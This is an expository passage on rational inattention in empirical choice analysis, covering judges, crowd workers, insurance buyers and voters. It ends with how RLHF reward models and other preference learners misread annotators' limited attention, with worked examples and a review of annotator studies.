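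If courts assign cases at random, a more lenient judge's cases can supply some of the missing information. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2018 study of bail that used such assignment to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a second judge releases 900 of 1,000 comparable defendants, and 180 fail to appear. Leaving chance aside, between 180 and 280 people in each group would fail to appear if everyone were released. Between 75 and 175 of the first judge's 300 detainees, or 25 to 58 percent, would therefore fail to appear if released. Her cut-off is then between 15 and 58 percent, so she considers a failure to appear as bad as somewhere between 0.7 and 5.7 needless detentions.

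Some preferences cannot be recovered even with such comparisons. A judge might value detention only when it prevents a crime, so her utility depends on both what the defendant does and what he would have done otherwise, and nobody observes both. *Triage Score* (2026) cites a proof by Koch and Imai that the expected value of such utilities is identifiable only if the two outcomes contribute to utility additively. The proof also assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, which is doubtful when the judge has met the defendant and the analyst has not.

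Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when an analyst can detect a judge's prediction mistakes without knowing her preferences or private information. Suppose 40 percent of the young defendants she releases fail to appear, while at most 25 percent of the older ones she detains would have failed to appear if released. If she predicted accurately and used one cut-off, it would have to be at least 40 percent, because the people she releases can't have an average risk above it, and at most 25 percent, because the people she detains can't have an average risk below it. Both bounds hold whatever she learned about individuals, so private information can't resolve the contradiction.

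The judge's preferences can explain her choices. If she thinks jail does more harm to the young, she may reasonably use a higher cut-off for them. The analyst therefore has to assume that some recorded characteristic matters to her only as a clue to risk. Otherwise, he can give each group its own cut-off and explain almost anything. The test would also be invalid if she responded to something unrecorded that changes the harm of detention, such as a defendant's sick child.

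Using this approach, Rambachan found systematic mistakes among a substantial share of New York City's judges. Some of these judges may have been economising on attention. His test assumes the judge can use the recorded characteristics at no cost, so a judge with forty cases to hear who never checks the defendant's age can fail it. To allow for costly attention, the analyst would have to pool defendants of all ages and apply NIAS only to the released and the detained as whole groups. In the two-judge example, the range is then 15 to 58 percent.

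## Consumers and workers whose tastes are not observed

In most market data, part of an option's value depends on a person's own tastes, and she may have to make an effort to find out how well it suits her. The analyst sees how many people chose each option and what the market looked like, but not the state. For example, nobody records whether an online task suited the worker who accepted it, whereas a radiologist's missed diagnosis may come to light later. Without the state, the analyst can't compute revealed posteriors, so he has to learn about attention costs from how choices change when prices, wages or descriptions change.

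### Assuming a shape for tastes

When so little is observed, the simplest approach is to assume formulas for tastes and attention costs and estimate a few parameters. Wang reviews three such models, which differ mainly in what people are uncertain about.

In *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice*, Brown and Jeon (2024) study people who have to work out how much they would pay out of pocket under each insurance plan. The analyst observes this amount. Brown and Jeon assume that the unit cost of information is an exponential function of observed characteristics and that tastes follow a Cardell distribution. They find that people gather more information when an uninformed choice could cost them more.

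The Cardell distribution makes the algebra easy. Let $a_j$ be the part of option $j$'s payoff that people know from the start, including its price, and let the part they must learn follow this distribution. If we choose units in which the spread of the second part is 1, the share of people who choose $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{a_j}{s-\lambda}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}.$$

With free information the divisor $s-\lambda$ is 1. With a $\lambda$ of 0.75 it is $1.25-0.75=0.5$, so shares respond twice as strongly to known payoffs. People who find it hard to learn how well a plan would suit them rely more on its price. But an analyst who sees only shares and prices can't tell whether people care a lot about money or find the plans hard to understand. He needs either a cost shifter or a record of what people were trying to learn, which Brown and Jeon have. (The formula also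 requires the shape of the taste distribution to change with $\lambda$ in exactly the right way, which is convenient but has no behavioural justification.)

Joo (2023), in *Rational Inattention as an Empirical Framework for Discrete Choice and Consumer-Welfare Evaluation*, does not specify what shoppers believe beforehand, but shows that some prior exists under which the model's choice probabilities are optimal. To shift the cost of attention, he uses retail promotions that inform shoppers about a product without making it better to use. Such promotions should have no effect on fully informed shoppers, so he can use them to test his model against one with full information.

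In Liao's *Identification of a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2024), people know their own tastes but are uncertain about something that affects everyone in a market, such as the quality of this year's products. The analyst doesn't observe it either, and must treat the distribution of private tastes as known. Under these assumptions, Liao studies what can be inferred from market shares about payoffs and priors. Liao also uses changes in which products are available to test whether people are fully informed, and shows how costly information can explain choices that fail the test.

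### A wage, a job description and a switch point

Wang recovers the unit cost of information without assuming a formula for either tastes or costs. Suppose a worker on an online marketplace sees a task with reward $z$ and a description of type $x$. Declining the task is worth 0 to her, and taking it is worth

$$\alpha+\delta z+\Omega.$$

Here $\alpha$ is how much the average worker likes the task apart from the pay, $\delta$ is the value of one more unit of reward, and $\Omega$ is how much better the task suits this worker than the average one. The worker knows how $\Omega$ is distributed among workers but has to think about the task to learn her own $\Omega$, at a unit cost $\lambda(x)$ that depends on the description. Wang sets the mean of $\Omega$ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so all payoffs and costs are measured in standard deviations of workers' tastes. The reward is the utility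 shifter and the description is the cost shifter.

If learning were free, she would take the task whenever the reward was at least

$$S=-\frac{\alpha+\Omega}{\delta},$$

her reservation wage. The share of workers who accept at a reward of €3 is then the share whose reservation wage is €3 or less. So the curve that plots acceptance against the reward is the cumulative distribution of reservation wages, and its variance is $1/\delta^2$. Widely spread reservation wages mean that pay matters little to workers compared with their tastes. Arthur Lewbel developed this way of reading choice curves in 1997 for people who know their payoffs.

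When learning is costly, Wang constructs a similar threshold. Let $p(z,x)$ be the share of workers who accept. Under the Shannon choice formula, a worker's log odds of accepting are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{\alpha+\delta z+\Omega}{\lambda}.$$

She therefore behaves as if she drew a random number $\varepsilon$ from the standard logistic distribution and accepted whenever

$$\alpha+\delta z+\lambda\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\;\ge\;-\Omega+\lambda\varepsilon.$$

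The left-hand side rises with the reward, so for each $\Omega$ and $\varepsilon$ she switches from declining to accepting at exactly one reward. Wang calls this reward the *switch point*. The share of workers who accept at reward $z$ is the share with switch points at or below $z$, so for each description, the choice curve is the cumulative distribution of workers' switch points.

At the switch point the two sides of the inequality are equal, so their variances must be equal too. The variance of the right-hand side is 1 plus $\lambda^2$ times the variance of $\varepsilon$. On the left, the log odds at a randomly drawn switch point also follow a standard logistic distribution, because $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 there. The two logistic terms cancel, which leaves

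$$\delta^2V+2\delta\lambda C=1,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the switch points for description $x$, and $C$ is their covariance with the log odds of acceptance at the same rewards. The analyst can compute both from the choice curve. $C$ is always positive, so $V$ is largest when information is free. If workers find it costly to learn whether a task suits them, they act less on their individual tastes and switch at more similar rewards.

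The analyst starts with the description for which $V$ is largest and takes $\lambda$ to be zero there, which reduces the identity to $\delta^2V=1$. If $V$ is 4, $\delta$ is 0.5. For a vaguer description with $V=3$ and $C=3.1$, the identity then gives

$$\lambda=\frac{1-0.25\times3}{2\times0.5\times3.1}=\frac{0.25}{3.1}\approx0.08.$$

If rewards are measured in euros, a euro is worth half a standard deviation of tastes, and a unit of information costs these workers the equivalent of 16 cents.

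The average switch point is $-\alpha/\delta$, which gives $\alpha$. This average should be the same for every description, so the analyst can use it to check his cost shifter. If workers switched at lower rewards on average when descriptions were vague, the vaguely described tasks would probably also be more pleasant. Once he knows $\alpha$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$, he can work out the distribution of $-\Omega+\lambda\varepsilon$ and remove the logistic part, whose distribution he knows. This leaves the distribution of tastes, which he needs to predict how many workers would accept if descriptions were clearer.

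When workers can choose among several tasks, Wang uses cases in which all but one pay so little that workers ignore the rest. The problem is then again a choice between one task and none.

### What the method requires

Wang's proof for two options depends on the following conditions:

- Some descriptions make the unit cost of information zero, or bring it arbitrarily close to zero.
- Workers' tastes are unrelated to the reward and the description, and the description affects only the attention cost.
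- Workers know the true distribution of tastes, and their attention cost is the Shannon cost.
- For each description, rewards vary continuously over some range. If information is costly, the range must include a reward at which some workers accept and others decline. If information is free, it must cover all reservation wages.

The condition on low costs is the hardest to check, because the data may not reveal a failure. Suppose the clearest description, with $V=4$ and $C=3.6$, actually has a unit cost of 0.08. The identity then implies a $\delta$ of 0.43, and the vaguer description has a $\lambda$ of 0.16. An analyst who assumed that the clearest description had a unit cost of zero would report half that $\lambda$, which roughly measures how much harder the vaguer description is than the clearest one.

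When information is costly, the choice curve is so smooth that any stretch of it determines the rest, so the condition on rewards looks mild. This helps less with real data, because the variance of the switch points depends heavily on workers with extreme switch points, and small errors in the observed stretch can become large errors further out. Wang's estimator avoids this extrapolation by searching for the tastes, payoffs and costs that bring the choice formula, averaged over workers, closest to the observed shares.

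### Tasks on Mechanical Turk

Wang applied the method to 137 postings on Amazon Mechanical Turk from the summer of 2017, using data that Dube and colleagues had collected. The postings form 35 groups, each made up of similar work that one requester offered at different rewards. Wang classified the descriptions by whether they specified the task ("find the agent's email address") and the workload ("inspect up to three search results").

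| What the description specifies | Postings | Estimated unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task and workload | 29 | 0.0033 |
| Workload only | 9 | 0.0079 |
| Neither | 16 | 0.0134 |
| Task only | 83 | 0.0164 |

Wang then used the estimates to predict how workers would respond if the unit costs were halved or removed. The elasticity in the next table is roughly the percentage rise in acceptance for each one percent rise in the reward, calculated by doubling all rewards.

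| | Estimated costs | Half the costs | Zero costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who accept | 2.62% | 8.90% | 12.87% |
| Share who accept at double the reward | 3.20% | 9.32% | 13.21% |
| Wage elasticity | 0.287 | 0.068 | 0.037 |

When workers can learn about tasks more easily, more of them discover that a task suits them and accept it at the original reward, so a rise in pay attracts fewer additional workers. This result depends on the estimated tastes. With other tastes, easier learning could lead workers to reject tasks they would otherwise have accepted.

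The data are too weak to establish any of these effects. The elasticity is 0.250 higher at estimated costs than at zero costs, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.504 to 1.627. The interval for the effect of free information on acceptance also includes zero. The interval for the unit cost runs from 0 to 0.60 for descriptions that specify only the task and is even wider for the clearest descriptions, so we can't conclude that costs are close to zero for any type of description. The estimated $\delta$ is 0.0017 per unit of the logarithm of the reward. This implies that doubling a worker's pay matters about a thousandth as much to her as a standard deviation of tastes, which is hard to believe. Wang also had no data on how many workers saw each posting, so the acceptance rates depend on his assumption of a fixed number per available assignment.

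When Wang replaced the flexible taste distribution with a Cardell distribution, the estimated attention cost fell to zero for every type of description, and the elasticity was 0.195. The flexible version fits the data better, though Wang did not test the difference formally. Whether these workers appear to have attention costs therefore depends on the taste distribution the analyst assumes.

### When people's beliefs may be wrong

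Kristensen and Zhu require only that attention costs be positive, not that they approach zero, but their analyst has to observe some of what people were uncertain about. Suppose people choosing insurance know each plan's premium but not their medical bills for the coming year. If the analyst sees the bills later, he can calculate $\lambda$ from how the odds of choosing a plan vary with them, as he did with the two tariffs. In Wang's application, the analyst has no measure of how well a task suited anyone, so he needs attention costs that approach zero.

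With at least three options, the analyst can also find out how much people value the things they have to learn about. When A turns out better than expected, fewer people choose B, and the effect of A's payoff on B's share equals the effect of B's payoff on A's share. So if one more unit of A's quality lowers B's share by two percentage points, and one more unit of B's quality lowers A's share by one point, a unit of A's quality must be worth twice as much as a unit of B's.

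What else he can recover depends on whether people differ in ways he doesn't observe and whether he knows their prior. The table lists Kristensen and Zhu's four cases. "Learned payoffs" are the parts of payoffs that people have to find out, and "known payoffs" are the parts they know from the start.

| Unobserved differences? | What the analyst knows about the prior | Learned payoffs | Unit cost of information | Known payoffs | Prior |
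|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | All of it, even if people are wrong | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered | Already known |
| No | Nothing | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered under restrictions | Recovered, once he has the known payoffs |
| Yes | The part about observed variables, and that people are right about the rest | Recovered | Only how it varies, under restrictions | Recovered under restrictions, once he has the unit cost | Largely known |
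| Yes | Nothing | Recovered | Only how it varies, under restrictions | No general result | Apparently not recoverable |

The restrictions on known payoffs limit how observed variables can interact. For instance, if both a plan's premium and the buyer's income matter, the analyst must specify in advance how income changes the effect of the premium, and can then estimate the separate effect of each. When people differ in unobserved ways, he can recover how the unit cost varies only if he already knows how at least one variable affects it. Even then, he must assume the level of the unit cost.

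Known payoffs are harder to recover because they influence choices in two ways. A lower premium makes a plan better in every state, and it also changes the plan's head start in the choice formula, by an amount that depends on the prior. When the analyst averages over people he can't tell apart, two different sets of known payoffs might lead to the same choices, and Kristensen and Zhu could not rule this out in general. But they show that it cannot happen if the prior is close enough to the true distribution. The prior can be further from the true distribution if known payoffs have a strong effect on average choices.

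All four cases also require the analyst to sort the observed variables correctly, which can be hard in the insurance example. Someone with a chronic illness already expects high bills, so her bills are partly a known payoff. If the analyst treated them as something she had to find out, he would mistake what she already knew for successful learning and underestimate her attention cost.

### Bounds without a model of attention

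An analyst who doesn't trust any model of attention can still bound people's preferences. Gualdani and Sinha (2020), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, allow each person to have any information, from none to complete knowledge of the state. They assume a form for the utility function and the prior, and ask which utilities could have led people to the observed choices, given some information they might have had.

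Suppose each tariff is equally likely to be cheaper, and tenants know this. The cheaper tariff is again worth 10 more to them, apart from any liking $t$ for A's supplier. Ninety percent sign for A, and the analyst has no record of which tariff was cheaper for whom. If he assumes that tenants knew which was cheaper, $t$ must be 10, because some but not all of those for whom B was cheaper must have signed for A, so they were indifferent. If he assumes they knew nothing beyond the odds, $t$ must be 0, because otherwise they would all have made the same choice. If he assumes nothing about what else they knew, $t$ could be anywhere from about −1.1 to 10.

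To find this range, he looks for probabilities of signing for A in each state that average 90 percent and satisfy NIAS. At the lower limit, all tenants sign for A when it is cheaper, and 80 percent do when it isn't. Those who sign for A then gain about 1.1 on average from lower bills, just enough to offset an equal dislike of the supplier. Gualdani and Sinha describe the same condition in terms of an all-knowing adviser whose recommendations people are willing to follow, which game theorists call a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. The conditions are linear in the unknown choice probabilities, so a computer can quickly check any proposed utility function.

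Gualdani and Sinha applied their method to survey data on the 2017 general election in the United Kingdom. In their model, voters know how far they are from each party on a few prominent issues, but may be uncertain about the candidates' qualities and the parties' positions on more technical questions. When they stopped assuming that voters were all fully informed, or all uninformed, about these matters, several conclusions reached under those assumptions no longer clearly held. They also predicted that if every voter became fully informed, fewer people would abstain and the Conservative and Labour parties would lose vote share.

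The bounds leave out the cost of attention, so they can't measure how much a clearer leaflet would help voters who would still have to read it.

### When the options themselves are hard to identify

The models so far have a single unit cost for everything a person might learn. But someone choosing health insurance may be uncertain both about what each plan covers and about what care she will need, and clearer plan descriptions would help only with the first. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, adds one parameter, $\eta$, to separate the two. The probability of ending up with an option of type $x$ in state $s$ becomes

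$$P(x|s)=\frac{\phi(x)^{\eta}\,P(x)^{1-\eta}\,\exp(u(x,s)/\lambda)}{\sum_y \phi(y)^{\eta}\,P(y)^{1-\eta}\,\exp(u(y,s)/\lambda)},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is how common type $x$ is among the options a person comes across before she looks into any of them. If $\eta$ is 0, people can identify the options for free, and this is the ordinary Shannon formula. As $\eta$ rises, choices depend more on what people happen to encounter.

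Suppose there is no uncertainty about the state, and a good plan is worth 10 more than a bad one. The formula then reduces to probabilities proportional to $\phi(x)\exp(u(x)/\eta\lambda)$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 9.1, the exponential term is three times as large for a good plan as for a bad one. When only one plan in ten is good, the odds of choosing a good one are 3 to 9, so three quarters of people choose a bad plan although everyone prefers a good one. If a comparison website changed its listings so that half the plans people saw were good, three quarters would choose a good one. In Engh's model, whenever $\eta$ is above zero, people have some chance of choosing any type of option they encounter, however bad it is.

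Engh shows that an analyst can recover $\eta$ from how choices change when a new product arrives. If two existing plans remain as common relative to each other as before, utilities and $\phi$ cancel when the analyst compares choices before and after the arrival. The change in the log odds between these plans in any state is then $1-\eta$ times the change in their overall log odds. For example, if the overall odds double but the odds in each state rise only by a factor of 1.41, $\eta$ is 0.5. The analyst can test the model by repeating the comparison in other states or with other pairs of plans. The method requires choices recorded by state, and the comparison is invalid if the new product displaces one of the two plans from the first page of results.

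A website that wants to help its users needs much less information, only how often people see and choose each type of option. Engh proves that showing a type more often raises users' welfare if its share of choices is larger than its share of the options people see, and that showing it less often raises their welfare if its share of choices is smaller.

### Options that people overlook

The main rival explanation is that people fail to notice some options but know what the ones they notice are worth. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti assume that a person notices each option with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and picks the best one she notices. They prove that choices from different menus reveal both her ranking of the options and these probabilities.

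Suppose a consumer notices $x$ 80 percent of the time and $y$ 50 percent of the time, and prefers $x$. Offered both, she takes $x$ 80 percent of the time, $y$ 10 percent and neither 10 percent. If $y$ is removed, she still takes $x$ 80 percent of the time, but if $x$ is removed, she takes $y$ 50 percent of the time. Only removing $x$ changes how often she takes the other option, so the analyst can conclude that she prefers $x$.

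Shares from a single menu can't distinguish this model from rational inattention, even when nobody takes one of the options, since under the Shannon cost people also leave out options that look unpromising. The analyst has to see how choices respond to changes in the market.

Adding an option can help show whether people are rationally inattentive or notice each option with a fixed probability. With fixed probabilities, a new option never makes an existing one more popular, but under rational inattention it can. Caplin and Dean's students took the tilted option more often when a bold one was available, which is evidence against fixed probabilities.

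Removing an option that nobody takes can provide evidence in the other direction. A rationally inattentive person has no reason to change her plan when she loses an option she would never have chosen. But the option might have affected what she noticed, perhaps by drawing her eye to a shelf. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay used this idea in 2012 to infer preferences. In their model, if removing an unchosen option changes what a person chooses, she must have noticed that option and preferred her original choice.

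The analyst can also look at how many people choose an option when it becomes very attractive in ways they can see without effort. Under rational inattention, almost everyone will eventually take a plan if its known premium keeps falling. But if a third of people never notice the plan, its share can't rise above two thirds. Few markets have prices that vary enough to show this ceiling.

Ordinary price changes are easier to find. Abaluck and Adams, in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, infer what people notice from asymmetries in how demand responds to prices. If people notice every option and know what each is worth, a €10 rise in plan A's price adds as much to plan B's share as a €10 rise in B's price adds to A's. Kristensen and Zhu's results imply that the same symmetry holds on average under the Shannon cost if people's priors are correct. But suppose A's customers look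 at other plans only when A's price rises. Many of them then switch to B, but they don't notice when B's price falls. This pattern is evidence that people overlook options, although wrong priors could also break the symmetry.

An employer who offers several health plans could give one group of employees a plain list of every plan and another group clearer explanations of the plans they already see. If people overlook plans, the list should change their choices. But Engh's model predicts a similar effect, because a list also changes which plans people come across. The employer could then also vary how much money depends on the choice. In Engh's model, people look harder when more money is at stake, but employees who don't know that a plan exists would still miss it.

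## How standard preference learners misread inattention

A *preference learner* is an algorithm that infers a utility or reward function from human choices. Its designers face the same problem as an analyst of market data, but they usually leave attention out of the model.

Some preference learners work from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm might take records of how people drive and look for a reward function that would make them drive that way. Others work from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company that trains a chatbot shows annotators a question with two answers and asks which is better. It then fits a *reward model*, which scores every answer so that the ones annotators picked tend to score higher, and trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

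Both methods need an assumption about how utility leads to choice. The usual one is the *Boltzmann choice rule*,

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(u(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b\exp(u(b)/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed noise level. With two answers it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of preferring one answer equal the gap in utility divided by $\tau$. The learner reverses this. If 73 percent of annotators prefer an answer, it puts the gap at one unit of $\tau$.

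*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the rule describes a person's failure to maximise her reward and does not model how she learns. As Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, designers usually treat the noise level as a constant. This amounts to assuming that every annotator is equally reliable on every comparison.

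### When the Boltzmann rule is right

Under the Shannon cost, a rationally inattentive person also follows this formula if the options look alike beforehand, with her unit cost of information $\lambda$ in place of $\tau$. So if annotators have no reason to expect either answer to be better, and $\lambda$ is the same for every comparison, a standard learner recovers the utility gaps up to scale.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes down what happens otherwise. If $\Delta$ is the gap an annotator would find after studying both answers fully, her log odds are

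$$\eta+\frac{\Delta}{\lambda},$$

where both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ can differ from one comparison to the next. The default $\eta$ includes the head start from her prior, along with any effect of layout or order. Xing uses rational inattention to motivate this formula. It follows exactly from the theory only if the annotator doesn't know the gap in advance and sometimes picks each answer.

### Defaults that look like tastes

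An analyst who fits ordinary logit to choices made under an uneven prior mistakes expectations for preferences, and a reward model makes the same error. Suppose an annotator believes that the longer of two answers has a 61.6 percent chance of being better. The answers always differ in value by 1, and her $\lambda$ is 1. Under the Shannon cost, she picks the longer answer 75 percent of the time overall, which is odds of 3 to 1. When the shorter answer is better, her odds of picking the longer one fall to $3/e\approx1.10$ to 1. She gets these comparisons wrong slightly more often than right, and the learner's estimate is that the longer answer is better by 0.10.

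Collecting more data won't reveal this error. Xing shows that if every answer has a head start that depends only on its own length or format, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the choices perfectly by adding the head start to the answer's score. The chatbot then learns to write longer answers even where annotators would have preferred shorter ones if they had read carefully.

Length seems to matter to real annotators. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared judgements of legal work before and after regenerating the worse answer to reverse which of the two was longer. From 300 such comparisons, it estimates that about 66 percent of annotators' advantage over chance in picking the better answer was associated with length. It cautions that this need not be a bias, because good legal work often needs space for nuance and edge cases.

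### A short pair and a long pair

Suppose now that annotators have no default and compare two pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is better than the other by 1. The answers in the first pair are short and easy to check, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The answers in the second pair are long, and $\lambda$ is 2.

| | Short pair | Long pair |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1 | 1 |
| Share who prefer the better answer | 88% | 62% |
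| Log odds | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gap inferred with a noise level of 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Gap inferred with a noise level of 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gap inferred with a noise level of 2 | 4 | 1 |

At any noise level the designers choose, the learner infers a gap a quarter as large for the long pair. It mistakes the annotators' difficulty in seeing the difference for a weak preference.

Developers who train a chatbot on these inferred gaps usually penalise it for moving too far from how it behaved beforehand. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of giving the better answer over the worse one by the exponential of the inferred gap. With a noise level of 1, that factor is 7.4 for the short pair and 1.6 for the long one, when it should be 2.7 for both. The chatbot therefore improves too little at long answers, which are also the hardest for users to check.

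Collecting more labels reduces the uncertainty in the learner's estimate, but the estimate still settles on the wrong gap. Even identifying the better answer takes more labels when attention is costly. Xing derives a lower limit on the number needed, which is about 12 times as high for the long pair as for the other.

### Accuracy and stakes

Under the Boltzmann rule, accuracy also rises with the stakes, at a rate set by the noise level. The accuracy of Dean and Neligh's students rose too slowly to fit any single noise level. A learner that wasn't given the stakes would infer from their choices that a 95-point prize was worth about 1.6 times as much as a 5-point one, instead of 19 times. Replacing the Boltzmann rule with the Shannon formula and a constant $\lambda$ would not help, because the two are the same here.

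Annotators' attention also depends on what they themselves stand to gain or lose. Suppose a company pays a fixed bonus for each correct label. Under the Shannon cost, an annotator should then be equally accurate whether one answer is slightly better or vastly better, because she earns the same either way. A learner could infer from her choices which answer is better, but not how much better. In practice, large differences are probably easier to notice, as they were for the people who counted coloured balls. The learner would then be measuring how noticeable a difference is, which may be a poor guide to how much it matters to the chatbot's users.

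### Options that nobody examined

Tenants who are sure enough that A is cheaper sign for it without reading the price sheets. From their choices, a Boltzmann learner would infer that they dislike B without limit, or as much as the learner's designers allow. The same could happen with a driver who never tries a side street, or a shopper who never opens the second page of results.

Annotators see both answers but don't always read them to the end. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 paid annotators to compare pairs of chatbot answers on a screen that blurred the text except where they pointed the mouse. The annotators skipped an average of about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. If a serious error appears only in a final paragraph that nobody reads, it can't affect the labels, so they don't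 train the reward model to penalise it.

Stopping early can be sensible, since an annotator who has already seen a bad mistake gains little from reading on. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed had looked at almost the same share of the words as those who agreed, so skipping words doesn't explain the disagreement in their data.

### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

When $\lambda$ varies, the learner can get the order of the answers wrong as well as the gaps between their values. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. A could be a careful answer whose merits take effort to see.

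| Comparison | True gap | λ | Share who prefer the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 2.5 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 88% |

In every comparison, most annotators choose correctly. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives A a score of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B's easy win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

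The log odds in these data are 0.4 from A to B, 2 from B to C, and $-0.4$ from C back to A. They add up to 2, but any single set of scores would make them add up to zero, so a learner can at least detect that no such set fits the data. Lipnowski and Ravid use the same kind of loop test to check a cost function across menus.

Xing applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers from different language models. The data cover 32 models and 15,001 votes. About 4.2 percent of the variation in log odds was looping variation, which no set of scores can fit. The amount expected from chance was 2.5 percent, and a difference this large would rarely arise by luck ($p=0.008$). The misfit is small, and it became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Varying attention could cause it, but so could pooling different voters and different questions.

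The scores could pass the test and still be wrong. The test can't detect head starts that depend only on the answer itself, and the short and long pairs don't form a loop because nobody compares an answer from a short pair with one from a long pair. Xing proves that without restrictions on defaults, any set of values can fit any set of comparisons.

### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

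A designer might respond by letting the learner work out for itself how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They call whatever turns a person's goals into actions her *planner*, $p$. If $R$ is her reward function and $\pi$ is her policy, meaning what she does in every situation, then

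$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and has to find the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. But any reward function is compatible with $\pi$, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because $\pi$ already covers them all.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

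- She wants nothing, and her planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and always fails.

A program that contains $\pi$ needs only a few more lines to produce any of these explanations. No explanation can be much simpler, because each must contain enough information to generate $\pi$. The true explanation also has a reversed version, in which the person has the opposite goals and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives, and this version takes barely more code than the true one.

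Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, since it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. This is a conjecture, which they support with evidence such as people's disagreement about what counts as rational. The result for absurd explanations also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. The reversed explanation is the harder problem for a designer, because a learner that adopted it would work against everything the person wanted.

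Lipnowski and Ravid's impossibility result rests on much stronger assumptions than Armstrong and Mindermann's. Lipnowski and Ravid fix the planner by assuming that a person maximises her utility minus a known attention cost, so only her utility is unknown. Almost any choices from one menu are then consistent with some utility function, but if the cost is smooth, those choices can still reveal the differences in utility between options. Armstrong and Mindermann leave both the goals and the planner unknown, so even these differences remain undetermined.

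We don't need to know the cost to rule out the worst explanations. Return to the 1,000 tenants who thought A was cheaper with probability 0.7. Let $g$ be what they gain from having A instead of B when A is cheaper, and $h$ what they gain from having B instead of A when B is cheaper. NIAS requires $675g\ge225h$ for those who signed for A and $75h\ge25g$ for those who signed for B, so

$$\frac{g}{3}\le h\le 3g.$$

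Neither gain can be negative, because tenants who wanted to overpay would have done better by switching their choices. If information always costs something, the gains can't both be zero either, because indifferent tenants wouldn't have acquired any information and their choices wouldn't have varied with the state. We can therefore recover the direction of people's preferences by assuming that they optimise subject to some attention cost. With a formula for that cost, we can also recover the relative size of the gains.

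This workaround has two limits. The calculation uses a record of which tariff was cheaper, but comparison data seldom record which answer was really better. It also assumes that people's attention is optimal, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, one that observation alone cannot supply. They discuss treating people's biases as the best use of limited computation and judge it extremely difficult to carry out. The assumption of optimal attention is also sometimes false, as Bronchetti and colleagues found when people undervalued reminders.

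### What is known about annotators' attention

No one appears to have published a direct test of rational inattention in preference annotators. Wang estimated crowd workers' information costs, but used data on which jobs they accepted rather than how carefully they did them. Most of the evidence on annotators concerns consistency, time and pay, and each finding has more than one possible explanation.

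Annotators often disagree with each other and with themselves. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, annotators agreed with each other 59 percent of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 cases. Ignoring ties, someone who picked her preferred answer 80 percent of the time in each session would repeat her choice 68 percent of the time. Consistency was low when people had called an answer only slightly better. The answers may have been nearly equal, or the difference may have been hard to see.

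Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Noise equally likely to push a label either way would not usually have that effect.

Annotators also disagree for reasons other than inattention. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disagreements between annotators and found that many were about personal taste, how long or structured an answer should be, or whether the chatbot should have refused. A learner that attributed every even split to inattention would discard these real differences.

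The time people take is a further clue, but an ambiguous one. In the mouse-tracking study, annotators who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than those who agreed (315). *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the standard psychological explanation, in which people accumulate evidence faster when one option is much better, so slow choices would indicate a small difference between the options. But people could also be slow when the difference is large but hard to find in a difficult text.

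Xing examined an experiment in which the experimenter set the gap between the options, so the effect of the gap can be separated from that of attention. Twenty-five people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, in 31,854 trials. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A given gap affected the log odds of a correct choice six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. If annotators differ as much, a single noise level will fit few of them. However, the task tested eyesight, which may vary between people differently than judgement of text does.

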